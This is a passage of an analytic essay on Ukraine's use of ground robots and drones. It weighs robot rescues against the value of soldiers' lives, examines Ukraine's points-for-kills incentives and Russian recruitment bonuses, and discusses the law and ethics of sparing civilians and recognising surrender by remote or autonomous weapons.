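Ukraine has attacked the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, both with soldiers and with a robot. Commandos landed there in August 2024, fought, destroyed equipment and withdrew. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to the same coast. Bidochko recounts that the ground robot rolled ashore and fired a machine gun at targets, using software that helped it aim. The account comes from the brigade that ran the operation, which believes this was the first time one robot had delivered another into combat.

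In early November 2026, Russian channels reported that a larger attempt, by 28 Ukrainian robots without infantry, had failed near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists 18 robots with two anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers, and eight with explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. Russian sources said that FPV drones and air-dropped bombs had stopped them, according to Channel 24. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agreed that the Russian drones had won.

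No Ukrainian infantry took part in the assault, so none died in it. Even if Russia destroyed all 28 robots, the loss at a million hryvnias each would be less than the state pays the families of two dead soldiers. Armed robots probably cost more than a million hryvnias each, but an army can still lose an attack like this and try again, which it could not keep doing if it sent a company of infantry each time.

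The robots' limits are mostly physical. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* explains that they struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. A robot can blow up the entrance to a dugout, but a person still has to go in and check for survivors. Defending is easier because it can consist largely of shooting at whoever approaches. The Lowy Institute mentions a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for about 45 days.

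Ukrainian commanders want to go much further. The Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026. Fedorov, by then out of office, said in September that he wanted an assault without infantry within a year (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*). President Zelensky ordered the army to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026, the Milwaukee Independent reports.

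A commander in the Third Army Corps told Channel 24 that robots did up to 80 percent of supply work and 90 percent of evacuations in its autumn offensive near Lyman, and replaced about 6,000 infantrymen. The commander was probably counting the men who would otherwise have carried loads and stretchers. The corps still needed people to run the robots.

### Six robots for one soldier

In autumn 2025 a severely wounded Ukrainian soldier lay for 33 days, with a tourniquet on, in a settlement under Russian control. The First Separate Medical Battalion and neighbouring units sent six robots to fetch him, one after another, but mines, drones and gunfire destroyed them all.

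The seventh was a MAUL, a vehicle that the battalion builds on a quad bike's frame, with an armoured capsule for one casualty. Haladei (2025), in *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike*, describes the trip. The robot hit a mine on the way in and drove the remaining 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel. On the way out a drone dropped a munition on it, but the capsule protected the man inside. He survived the journey, which took almost six hours.

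Haladei puts the price of a MAUL at 1 to 1.5 million hryvnias, or about $24,000 to $36,000. Four of the lost robots belonged to the neighbouring units and may have been other models. At MAUL prices, the account looks like this:

| Item | Hryvnias | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Six destroyed robots | 6–9 million | $143,000–214,000 |
| Seventh robot, if beyond repair | 1–1.5 million | $24,000–36,000 |
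| **Total** | **7–10.5 million** | **$166,000–250,000** |
| State payment to the family if he had died | 15 million | $357,000 |

The last line is the "fifteen million" at which the robot operator Hornet valued his own life. The robots therefore cost less than the soldier's death would have cost the Ukrainian state, even without counting what his life was worth to him. The savings went to the state, which would have paid the soldier's family, but volunteer donations paid for almost all of the MAUL project, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (2025).

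The table leaves out labour. A squad leader says in ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025) that a MAUL replaces an evacuation crew of four but takes three to six people to control. It keeps rescuers out of danger but doesn't save many working hours. The table also leaves out the other work the lost robots could have done. Until units replaced their lost robots, other soldiers may have had to carry supplies on foot.

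Robot rescues still put some people at risk. Ukrainska Pravda's reporter watched the same battalion fetch two other wounded men. The operators worked from a control point with a quarter-second delay on their commands, so they had to steer for where the robot was about to be. The soldiers loading the second man had just closed the capsule over him when a drone exploded above it and lightly injured them.

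If the battalion had sent six crews of four instead of the six robots, and lost them all, 24 people would have been killed or wounded. More likely, the commander would have stopped after one or two attempts and left the man to die. So the robots' main benefit may have been to allow a rescue that nobody could have justified with human crews, rather than to prevent 24 casualties.

The battalion's chief of staff called the 15 million "cynical" and said the rescues also gave soldiers a motivation to fight that money could not buy.

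### The value of a statistical life

Many governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. This is the total amount that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that prevent, on average, one death among them. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the value the U.S. Department of Transportation uses for 2025.

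Economists estimate such values from people's choices, for example how much extra pay they accept for a slightly more dangerous job. The result is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. It depends on income, because poorer people have less to spend on safety. Income per person in Ukraine is about a fifteenth of the American level, and scaling the American value in proportion gives roughly $950,000. The figure is lower because Ukrainians have less left for other needs after each dollar they spend on safety, not because their lives matter less than Americans' lives.

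Even if his life is valued at $950,000, the rescue was worth several times what it cost. The money for the first six robots was already gone, so we can judge the seventh attempt on its own. If the man would otherwise have died, risking a $36,000 robot was worthwhile if it had at least about a 4 percent chance of saving him. However, this calculation assumes that no other soldier needed the robot more. It also treats a specific man in a cellar as if he were one of thousands of people facing a small risk, but most people feel a stronger duty to someone they can identify.

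In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) used restricted military data to study what happened when the US Army replaced lightly protected vehicles with better-armoured ones. For infantry units, they estimated that the armour cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, their threshold for good value. The armour did not reduce deaths in administrative and support units.

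The army then bought even heavier vehicles, including the MRAP, whose hull is built to withstand mines. The two economists, quoted in the article *The MRAP*, said these vehicles cost about $600,000 each but saved no more lives than medium armour, which had saved one infantryman for every seven vehicles.

Gayl (2013), in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, objected that the study ignored how soldiers had died and whether they were in a vehicle at the time. He wanted to compare deaths per insurgent attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that this would miss the vehicles' effect on when, where and how attacks happened. If soldiers with better armour drive down more dangerous roads, each attack may kill fewer of them while the unit's total deaths stay the same. Total deaths are the better measure for a government that wants to know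 how many lives its money saved.

Ground robots could have a similar side effect. A commander with reliable robot deliveries may leave men in a forward trench for longer, or hold a position he would otherwise have abandoned. Counting the trips that soldiers no longer make would then overstate the lives saved. In 2024 the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent, but it based the estimate on a model rather than a comparison of real units.

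That comparison should now be possible, because more than a hundred units started using robots at different times in early 2026. Researchers could check whether total casualties fell in each unit after its robots arrived, compared with similar units still waiting for theirs. They would need casualty figures for each unit, which Ukraine keeps secret.

We can work out how many deaths the robots would have to prevent to justify their cost. A manufacturer told Bidochko's sources in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. At a million hryvnias each, those losses come to 60 to 150 million hryvnias a month, or $1.4 to $3.6 million. The robots would save the state money if they prevented four to ten deaths a month in that brigade. If a life is valued at $950,000, they would be worth their cost if they prevented two to four.

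### Points for killing

Ukraine also puts explicit prices on enemy soldiers, in points rather than money. A unit earns points once officials have confirmed its hit on video, and can spend them on drones and other equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market. The table below shows the points for people in late 2025. Its last column uses the spring 2025 price of a Vampire heavy bomber drone, which was 43 points.

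| Result | Points | Vampire drones it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 | 0.2 |
| Killing a soldier | 12 | 0.3 |
| Killing a drone pilot | 25 | 0.6 |
| Capturing a soldier | 120 | 2.8 |

The rewards reflect what each result is worth to Ukraine. Killing a pilot earns about twice as much as killing a rifleman because the pilot has more military value. A prisoner earns ten times as much as a dead soldier because Ukraine can exchange him for one of its own people in Russian captivity. The government changes the rewards when its needs change. In 2025 it doubled the reward for killing an infantryman from six points to 12, as Russia came to rely on small groups of men on foot.

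The case for the system is that drones are scarce and some units use them much better than others. Suppose one unit gets a hit with one drone in five and another with one in ten. Splitting 1,000 drones equally produces 150 hits, while giving them all to the better unit produces 200. The government can also see from the videos which weapons work, and a unit can order what it needs instead of waiting for a ministry to predict it.

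But the weaker unit may be the one holding the road to a city, and its soldiers will be in more danger if it gets fewer drones. A crew can also do useful work without hitting anyone, for example by making a route too dangerous to use. Soldiers told the BBC in 2025 that some units argued over who deserved credit for a hit, and that some attacked vehicles already out of action to earn points.

At a meeting in November 2025, Ukraine's top military leaders were told that soldiers received no points for evacuating the wounded. A crew could spend weeks saving a comrade and earn nothing, while a crew that killed a rifleman in an afternoon earned 12 points. Farrell reports that units now earn points for each successful ground robot mission, including supply and evacuation. This corrects the incentive, but it also gives units a reason to log as many missions as possible, so part of the growth in the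 ministry's count may come from better reporting.

Many people object that the points make killing resemble a video game and turn a human being into a way of buying equipment. Kant thought that anything with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, but that a person has a dignity that nothing can replace. Defenders can answer that every army ranks its targets, and that the points merely put numbers on the ranking. Points also buy weapons for the unit, so they are not a cash bounty.

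That answer is not enough, because the tariff not only helps commanders choose between lawful targets but also affects what a crew wants when it decides whether to attack. Killing earns four points more than wounding. If officials awarded the extra points when a crew returned to kill a wounded man, they would be rewarding a war crime whenever he was no longer able to fight. They could remove this incentive by awarding the same points for both, with little military disadvantage, since a badly wounded soldier is also out of the battle.

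Livingstone also quotes Fedorov as saying that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and that above 200 "further advance becomes impossible". Russia may still advance above that rate, because its leaders decide how many soldiers a square kilometre is worth to them, and they have repeatedly accepted more losses than outsiders expected.

### What Russia pays for a soldier

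The prices Russia puts on soldiers are the bonuses it pays its own recruits for signing an army contract. In August 2024 President Putin more than doubled the federal bonus to 400,000 roubles, then about $4,600. Regions and cities add their own bonuses, which they raise or cut as recruitment changes. Moscow's was 1.9 million roubles, and the city advertised a total of 5.2 million for the first year, including pay.

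If the soldier dies, a decree that Putin signed in March 2022 entitles his family to 5 million roubles. Insurance and another lump sum add several million more, and many regions also make a payment.

The Russian economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calls this system "deathonomics". He calculated, in figures published by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, that the family of a 35-year-old man who serves for a year and is then killed would receive about 14.5 million roubles ($150,000) in pay and compensation. In some regions, he said, this was more than the man would have earned as a civilian by the age of 60.

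The claim holds for poor regions but not for Russia as a whole. Spread over 25 years, 14.5 million roubles comes to about 48,000 a month, while the average Russian wage in 2024 was nearly 90,000. This helps explain why the army recruits so heavily in poor places. A family there may receive more money at once than it has ever had, which makes it harder for relatives to protest about how the soldier died.

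We can use the bonuses to estimate how much recruits are paid for their risk. Suppose a man expects to earn 4 million roubles more in his first year than he would at home, and thinks he has a one in five chance of being killed. He is accepting danger at a rate of 20 million roubles per death, or about $230,000. Even adjusted for Russian incomes, that is far below the American value of a statistical life. But this figure reflects what people want only if they choose freely and know the odds. Some recruits come from prison or sign under pressure, and Russia hides its casualty figures.

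The Russian government can afford these prices. At 14.5 million roubles each, 100,000 deaths would cost 1.45 trillion roubles, between 3 and 4 percent of federal spending in 2025. The government can also delay some death payments, because a family usually can't claim them while the army lists the soldier as missing.

Ukraine, too, has offered recruits money since February 2025. Men aged 18 to 24, who are too young for the draft, can get a million hryvnias, about the price of one ground robot, for serving a year.

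### Whose lives became more valuable

In military terms, almost every Ukrainian soldier has become more valuable since 2024, because the army has so much trouble replacing soldiers. Robots have reduced the need for carriers and stretcher-bearers, but the army badly needs those men as infantry. Skilled operators on both sides have gained the most value.

Russian contract soldiers have become more expensive, yet their commanders still send them into attacks that kill very large numbers of them. The treasury pays the bonuses and compensation, and higher payments protect soldiers only if the person who decides to risk them also has to pay. The officer who orders an attack may lose his post if he misses a deadline for taking a village, so sending another group of infantry can seem worthwhile to him.

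The payments have lowered the political value of these men's lives, though not of conscripts' lives. In Ukraine, the rescues may have raised the political value of soldiers' lives, because other families can now expect the army to send robots to rescue their sons.

None of this changes the moral worth of any of these lives, including those of the Russians whom Ukrainian crews attack for points. The reward for taking prisoners encourages crews to spare some Russians, but it depends on Russia's willingness to trade a Ukrainian for each prisoner. If the exchanges stopped, a prisoner would be worth much less to Ukraine, but its soldiers would still have the same duty to accept his surrender.

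## How much risk an attacker must accept to spare others, 2005 to 2026

Accepting a surrender can be dangerous, because the person surrendering may be hiding a grenade, or his comrades may still be shooting. Soldiers also take a risk when they search a house for civilians instead of blowing it up. Armies have long cited these risks to justify killing people they could have spared. If a machine can take the risks instead, the attacker needs some other reason to kill those people.

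### Whose lives come first

In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed a code of ethics for fighting terrorism. They argued that a soldier keeps his right to life, so his state may risk his life only as far as its own security and its civilians' safety require. *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013) sets out the order of priority that results from this argument. Under the code, a state must first protect its own civilians and any others under its effective control, then its soldiers, and only then civilians elsewhere. The code therefore put what lawyers call "force protection", measures that lower the risk to one's own soldiers, ahead of sparing civilians outside the state's control.

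Suppose fighters are launching rockets from a building in a town that the army does not control. Storming the building would kill three soldiers and one civilian, while bombing it would kill ten civilians and no soldiers. Under Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, the army may bomb the building if stopping the rockets is important enough to justify ten civilian deaths. If the army controlled the town, it would have to storm the building instead, because the ranking would then place the residents' lives above the soldiers'.

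Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must take risks to spare civilians, whichever side the civilians belong to. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had seized an Israeli kibbutz, and asked how carefully the army should fight if the people trapped there were Israelis, foreign visitors or Lebanese villagers. They answered that it should take the same care each time, so in this example the soldiers must storm the building. *Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (2012) quotes the one limit they set, that soldiers "don't have to take suicidal risk". Three deaths in a team of three would be suicidal, but three among thirty attackers would mean a one in ten chance of dying, which armies do sometimes ask of soldiers.

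The philosopher David Luban also rejects Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, but he values soldiers' and civilians' lives equally. In the example he reaches the same answer as Margalit and Walzer, because storming the building would kill four people and bombing it would kill ten. The two views could give different answers if the building were better defended and storming it would kill 12 of 100 soldiers and one civilian. A simple count would then favour bombing, which would kill 10 people instead of 13, but Margalit and Walzer would still send the soldiers in. Luban is more cautious than to rely on a simple count, and argues that in practice protecting civilians must usually come before protecting soldiers.

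Strictly ranking civilians' and soldiers' lives leads to strange results whichever group comes first. Nearly everyone accepts that some military targets justify some risk to civilians. *Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* points out that if any risk to a civilian outweighs any risk to soldiers, those targets must justify any risk to soldiers. A commander could then sacrifice a battalion to destroy an ammunition store worth only one civilian's life. Margalit and Walzer's exception for suicidal risk avoids the worst of this. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking has the opposite problem, since without the requirement of proportionality it would permit sacrificing any number of foreign civilians to save one soldier.

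Critics accused Israel of following the code in its three-week war against Hamas in Gaza in 2008 and 2009. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem counted 773 Palestinians killed who had taken no part in the fighting, while the army put the number at 295. Ten Israeli soldiers died, four of them from friendly fire. According to Bohrer and Osiel, Margalit and Walzer linked the army's conduct to the code in the Hebrew version of their article but took no position on this in the English one. The death tolls can't settle whether the army followed the code, since heavy firepower and fighting in crowded streets would also produce a large gap between civilian and soldier deaths.

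The law doesn't settle how much risk soldiers must take to spare civilians. British military doctrine in 1996 told commanders that they might sometimes have to accept more danger to their own forces to do so. The British manual of 2004 was vaguer, and said the law was unclear about how much risk they had to accept.

### When robots storm the building

Now suppose that robots storm the building. Six of them are lost, and one civilian still dies. The three views then agree:

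| Storming costs | Bombing costs | Kasher and Yadlin | Margalit and Walzer | Simple count of lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 soldiers, 1 civilian | 10 civilians | Bomb | Storm | Storm |
| 12 soldiers, 1 civilian | 10 civilians | Bomb | Storm | Bomb |
| 6 robots, 1 civilian | 10 civilians | Storm | Storm | Storm |

Kasher and Yadlin rank foreign civilians last among people but ahead of machines. If an attacker can send robots instead of soldiers, its remaining reasons to bomb are the price of the robots and the time they take.

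Six robots cost $144,000, at a million hryvnias (about $24,000) each. They save nine civilians, at $16,000 per civilian. In their study of American armoured vehicles, Rohlfs and Sullivan treated spending up to $7.5 million to save one soldier as good value. An army that would spend that much to save one of its own soldiers, but wouldn't spend $16,000 to save a foreign civilian, would be valuing the soldier more than 450 times as highly. Kasher and Yadlin say that soldiers come first, but their argument doesn't support a ratio like that.

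Robots can also be scarce, and then their price understates the harm of losing them. A unit that loses six robots may have to send soldiers on supply runs again. If an average of one soldier died for every two robots lost, the attack would still lead to three soldiers' deaths, and the original disagreement would return.

Delay matters most if the rockets are killing people. Suppose they kill one person in the attacker's own country every two hours. The robots save nine civilians, so if every life counts equally, they could take up to 18 hours longer than a bomb. Kasher and Yadlin would allow hardly any delay, because they rank the people under the rockets highest.

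Robots cannot yet clear a building as infantry can, but they could look inside before a strike or use a loudspeaker to tell residents to leave. Bohrer and Osiel describe a case in which the enemy is holding a captured soldier in a house with an elderly couple who cannot escape. If her company storms the house, the couple will probably die in the crossfire. A robot would not have to shoot to protect itself, so there might be less crossfire, though the captors could still kill the couple.

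States accept only part of this reasoning. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which neither the United States nor Israel has ratified, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when they choose their weapons and methods. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* lets commanders weigh the time, resources or money a precaution would take. A commander who has robots must therefore consider using them, but the manual doesn't always require him to use them. Blum observes that people already expect rich armies to use precise weapons despite the extra expense, because they feel that an army able to spare civilians has a duty to do so.

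How armies fight depends on which consequences of fighting restrain them. In Afghanistan, NATO relied less on air strikes from 2009, and more of its soldiers died, which increased the pressure on governments to withdraw. After a change of command in June 2010, coalition aircraft flew 50 percent more attack sorties than in the same period a year earlier, and civilian casualties rose. If soldiers' deaths led to the increase in sorties, effective robots might have prevented it.

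In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said that in the Gaza war, which began in 2023, the army dropped cheap unguided bombs on suspected low-ranking militants in their homes to save expensive precise bombs for more important targets. The army replied that it assesses each target individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians. Aircrews over Gaza faced little danger whichever bomb they used. If the officers were right, the army let civilians die to save money and scarce weapons. Armies will still face that choice once robots have removed the danger to soldiers.

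### Killing soldiers who could be captured

Blum's proposals would extend some of this care to enemy soldiers. Civilians are protected from attack unless they take part in the fighting. Her test of threat starts from the opposite presumption, so soldiers could be attacked unless the attacker had reason to believe that they posed little or no threat.

The threat a soldier poses depends on his job, the time and the place. Blum suggests judging the job by asking whether a civilian doing the same work would be a lawful target. Under current law, an enemy may kill an army cook but probably not a contractor's cook. She illustrates time and place with a 1993 football match in a Sarajevo neighbourhood, where Bosnian Serb forces shelled off-duty Bosnian soldiers and about 200 spectators. The UN tribunal treated the harm to the civilians as the crime and found nothing unlawful in targeting the players.

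Retreating soldiers are harder to judge, because they may come back. In February 1991 American aircraft attacked an Iraqi convoy fleeing Kuwait on what reporters called the Highway of Death, and killed hundreds of soldiers. The attack was lawful, but Blum argues that retreating soldiers might never return to battle, or the war might end before they do. She also notes that senior commanders made the decision, so the pressure on a young soldier making a split-second decision is no defense.

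Blum's second test requires an attacker to use the least harmful means, which includes preferring capture to killing and, where possible, aiming at vehicles and weapons rather than people. She defended both tests again in 2017, but she presents them as proposals rather than existing law.

Goodman (2013) argues in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* that the law already contains a narrower rule of this kind. He bases this on the First Additional Protocol's ban on unnecessary suffering and its protection of people who are completely defenceless. In one of his examples, soldiers find an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoot him. In another, a platoon with plenty of time drops three grenades on an enemy fighter hiding at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no food or rope. Goodman thinks killing is unlawful when it is so clearly unnecessary. He wrote on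 the national security law blog Lawfare that the rule applies, for example, when capture would work equally well and put none of the attacker's forces at risk.

Many military lawyers disagree with Goodman. Corn, Blank and colleagues, in *Capture Instead of Kill*, accused him of confusing law with policy, and Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, also disputed his reading of the law. When the ICRC included a similar restriction in its 2009 guidance, several of the experts it had consulted objected. However, an Israeli High Court judgment on targeted killings, which Goodman cites in *What Barack Obama won't say about drones*, gives him some support. It required less harmful means where they were available and made the risk to soldiers a key factor.

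Robots would make Goodman's narrow rule apply much more widely. Infantry would have to approach a soldier with a rifle in a dugout to capture him, so the rule lets them throw a grenade instead. An armed robot with a loudspeaker can wait outside without endangering anyone on its own side. If the enemy has a one in five chance of destroying a $24,000 robot while it waits, waiting costs $4,800 on average. Goodman's rule might still permit the grenade, because a capture attempt that could lose a scarce robot does not work equally well. Blum's rule would require the attacker to accept the loss if he could afford it.

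Blum recognised in 2010 that drones make it hard to say whom a soldier threatens. The man in the dugout can hurt only the robot for now, but he still threatens anyone who comes past later, so his protection depends on the requirement to use the least harmful means.

Even a machine can wait only so long before attacking. A small attack drone may have only a few minutes of battery left, and its crew usually cannot land it safely with live explosives attached. Sparing a man then means losing the drone, but losing a cheap drone is a weak reason to kill him. The danger that he will return to fight is a stronger one. If one in five spared soldiers returns, and every ten who return kill one defender, sparing 50 men leads to one defender's death. Someone who values all lives equally would accept this, but a government that puts its own soldiers first would not. Capturing the men avoids the problem,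 so the case for sparing soldiers is strongest when a robot can take them prisoner.

The legal scholar Janina Dill objects that rules like Blum's are too vague to guide soldiers in battle. Blum answers in *LJIL Symposium* that we must weigh the extra complexity against the lives it would save. Remote control strengthens her answer, because an operator can replay the video and ask a colleague, and hesitating won't get him killed.

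Rules that demand more from armies with better equipment give armies a reason not to buy it. One side may follow the rules while the other exploits them. Captors also need somewhere to hold prisoners, and Goodman quotes a counterterrorism adviser to President Obama who admitted that the lack of places to detain suspects created an incentive to kill them. Robots can't remove that incentive, though prisoner exchanges and the points Ukraine awards for captures encourage soldiers to take prisoners.

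### Robots that can hold fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might commit fewer crimes than soldiers, partly because they are expendable. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until someone shoots at it. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin cited a 2006 US military survey in Iraq in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

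Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, describe Arkin as permitting robots if fewer people would die than in a war between humans. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, also compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers rather than with an ideal. This is a fair way to judge a new weapon, but a remotely controlled robot is also expendable, so it can hold fire just as easily as an autonomous one. Autonomy removes an operator who might act in anger but might also notice that something is wrong.

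Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller also defend autonomous weapons, but they think a lower death toll isn't enough. Suppose three soldiers and one civilian would die if human soldiers stormed a building, while autonomous robots would kill two civilians. Using the robots cuts total deaths from four to two, which satisfies Arkin's condition, but one more civilian dies so that three soldiers can stay safe. The robots may therefore fail Simpson and Müller's test, which is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly.

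They compare weapons to bridges and medicines, which must meet a standard of reliability. One patient who hallucinates after taking an anti-malaria drug does not prove that the drug is unsafe. Regulators need to know how many others took it and what happened to them. In the same way, a single wrongful killing might not show that an autonomous weapon had failed its standard. Judging the weapon would require a record of all its attacks, which armies would probably want to keep secret.

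Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), object that Arkin concentrates on crimes soldiers commit out of fear or rage. Some of the worst killing in history was systematic, with officials sorting people into categories and others killing them as a matter of routine. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage the same habits, because they treat people as objects that match a description and make it easier for users to kill without thinking about individuals.

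This objection is much stronger for weapons aimed at people, since an autonomous missile that looks for tanks has little in common with a massacre of prisoners. It also reveals a weakness in Arkin's argument. His robot can wait, but a commander decides whether it will. Robert Graves could decide for himself not to shoot the German he saw bathing. A machine would spare that man only if someone had designed it to, and the law of war does not require anyone to design it that way.

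### From Faylaka Island to the Donbas

The First Additional Protocol forbids attacking anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Killing someone who has surrendered is a war crime. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, explain that the treaties do not list the signals a soldier must give. Many military manuals recognise laying down a weapon and raising both hands as surrender. A white flag is less clear, because it traditionally means only that someone wants to talk.

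The US Defense Department adds the condition that the other side must be able to accept the surrender. Its manual gives the example of an anti-aircraft crew who fire at one plane and raise their hands seconds before a second plane attacks, whose pilot cannot land and take them prisoner. Jasutis and colleagues reply that the protocol contains no such condition, so a clear surrender protects a soldier whether or not anyone can take him prisoner. Most drones cannot take prisoners, so under the US condition soldiers might often be unable to surrender to them.

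In the 1991 Gulf War, several Iraqi soldiers signalled their surrender to a Pioneer drone that was inspecting damage from naval gunfire on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City. The drone only relayed video to the Americans, who understood the signals, and coalition troops landed and took the Iraqis prisoner.

In Iraq in 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter attacked a truck, then reported that the two insurgents inside had got out and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them both. Jasutis and colleagues agree with the scholar Adam Roberts that the advice was wrong. Better sensors would not have saved the men, because the crew had already recognised the surrender.

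Ukraine made surrender to drones a standard procedure. Under its "I Want to Live" project, a Russian soldier calls a hotline and receives a time and place. When the drone arrives, he raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge this, then leads the soldier slowly to Ukrainian troops. If the soldier loses sight of the drone, he must wait for another. The project's spokesman said in January 2023 that it had received more than 4,000 requests.

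Many soldiers have no chance to arrange a surrender beforehand. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut pleaded by gesture with the crew of a drone that was attacking him. The crew decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He followed it while his own side fired at him. The crew had to interpret his gestures and change their plan, which is much harder to automate than a meeting at agreed coordinates.

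Ground robots then began to force surrenders. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region without using infantry in the attack. By its account, drones and robots carrying explosives struck the Russians' position. As another robot approached, the survivors held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines.

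In autumn 2026, Ukraine claimed a far larger success, the surrender of 250 Russian soldiers. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces in the Donbas dropped robots behind Russian lines and used "Trojan" armoured personnel carriers full of explosives. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) gives the operation's codename, Vivaldi, and describes the ground robots as remotely controlled. Because humans were still steering the machines, the capture does not show that an autonomous weapon could manage a surrender.

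Both sides have reported smaller cases. In July 2026 Channel 24 reported that, at the end of a two-day operation, three Russians near Pokrovsk had followed a drone with a loudspeaker to Ukrainian positions. A month earlier the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that a Russian drone had guided a trapped Ukrainian soldier to Russian lines. Armies publish such stories to encourage more enemy soldiers to surrender, and they have no reason to publish attempts to surrender that they ignored.

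UN monitors have recorded some of the cases that armies leave out. Between the end of August 2024 and early February 2025, they recorded 24 incidents in which Russian forces executed a total of 79 captured or surrendering Ukrainian soldiers. They also recorded Ukrainian forces executing a wounded Russian soldier in 2024. Drones let soldiers surrender across a wide stretch of ground, but only if the people who control the ground and the drones want to take prisoners.

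### Recognising a surrender

An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender for itself. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) explains why this is harder than finding a target. To identify an enemy soldier, software might look for a body-sized source of heat within half a metre of the radar reflection from a rifle. To recognise surrender, it must also work out what the soldier is doing, for example that he has dropped the rifle, left cover and raised his hands.

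Image recognition has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote, and software can now detect raised hands in a clear picture, but a drone may have to detect them through smoke or in a blurred thermal image. Sparrow also points out that the signs of surrender vary between armies and situations, so the machine has to infer what the soldier intends. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of forty soldiers who lay down their weapons and walk towards the enemy, and then twenty of them start to run. Those twenty may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire.

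Some soldiers also pretend to surrender and then attack. This is perfidy, which the law forbids because it makes everyone less willing to accept real surrenders. A machine that spared anyone with raised hands would be easy to trick, but making it too suspicious would lead it to kill people who were really surrendering.

Suppose drones find 10,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 100 are trying to surrender. The software recognises 95 percent of the real surrenders and mistakes 2 percent of the other soldiers for people surrendering:

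| | Software reports a surrender | Software attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering | 95 | 5 |
| Still fighting | 198 | 9,702 |

About two-thirds of the reported surrenders are false alarms, even though the software is usually right. An army tired of letting enemies go might make the software less sensitive, and so kill more soldiers who are surrendering. A human could quickly check the 293 reports, but this would not help the five surrendering men the software missed. Sparrow therefore thinks a human would have to approve every attack, not only the doubtful ones. Such a weapon would no longer be autonomous, and would be useless once jamming cut its link to the human.

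How well the software must recognize surrender depends on the standard. Arkin's standard is that it do at least as well as soldiers actually do. Sparrow notes that we already expect more of soldiers, who should make every reasonable effort to check whether someone is surrendering. One could also demand near-perfect accuracy, since a person who surrenders has a right not to be attacked. Software that missed 5 percent of surrenders would fail this last standard but might meet Arkin's. Armies don't systematically record how often their soldiers miss a surrender, so even Arkin's standard is hard to apply.

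Designers could avoid some of the problem by building weapons that attack only soldiers who are firing at that moment, since these would rarely hit anyone who was surrendering. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when such a weapon came near. Sparrow admits this would be useful in itself, but the weapon could do little else. He also considers giving military units electronic beacons to signal surrender, but an army that punishes its soldiers for surrendering is unlikely to issue them.

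*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects the view that these limits condemn autonomous weapons and sees the weapons as a further step towards less brutal war. One point in their favour is that an artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon strikes soon after it is fired, the person who fires it can take responsibility for checking for surrender. He is more worried about weapons that search for a long time and choose among many targets. A soldier has 120 times as long to surrender unnoticed during a drone's two-hour search as during a shell's one-minute flight.

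### When nobody is there to take the prisoner

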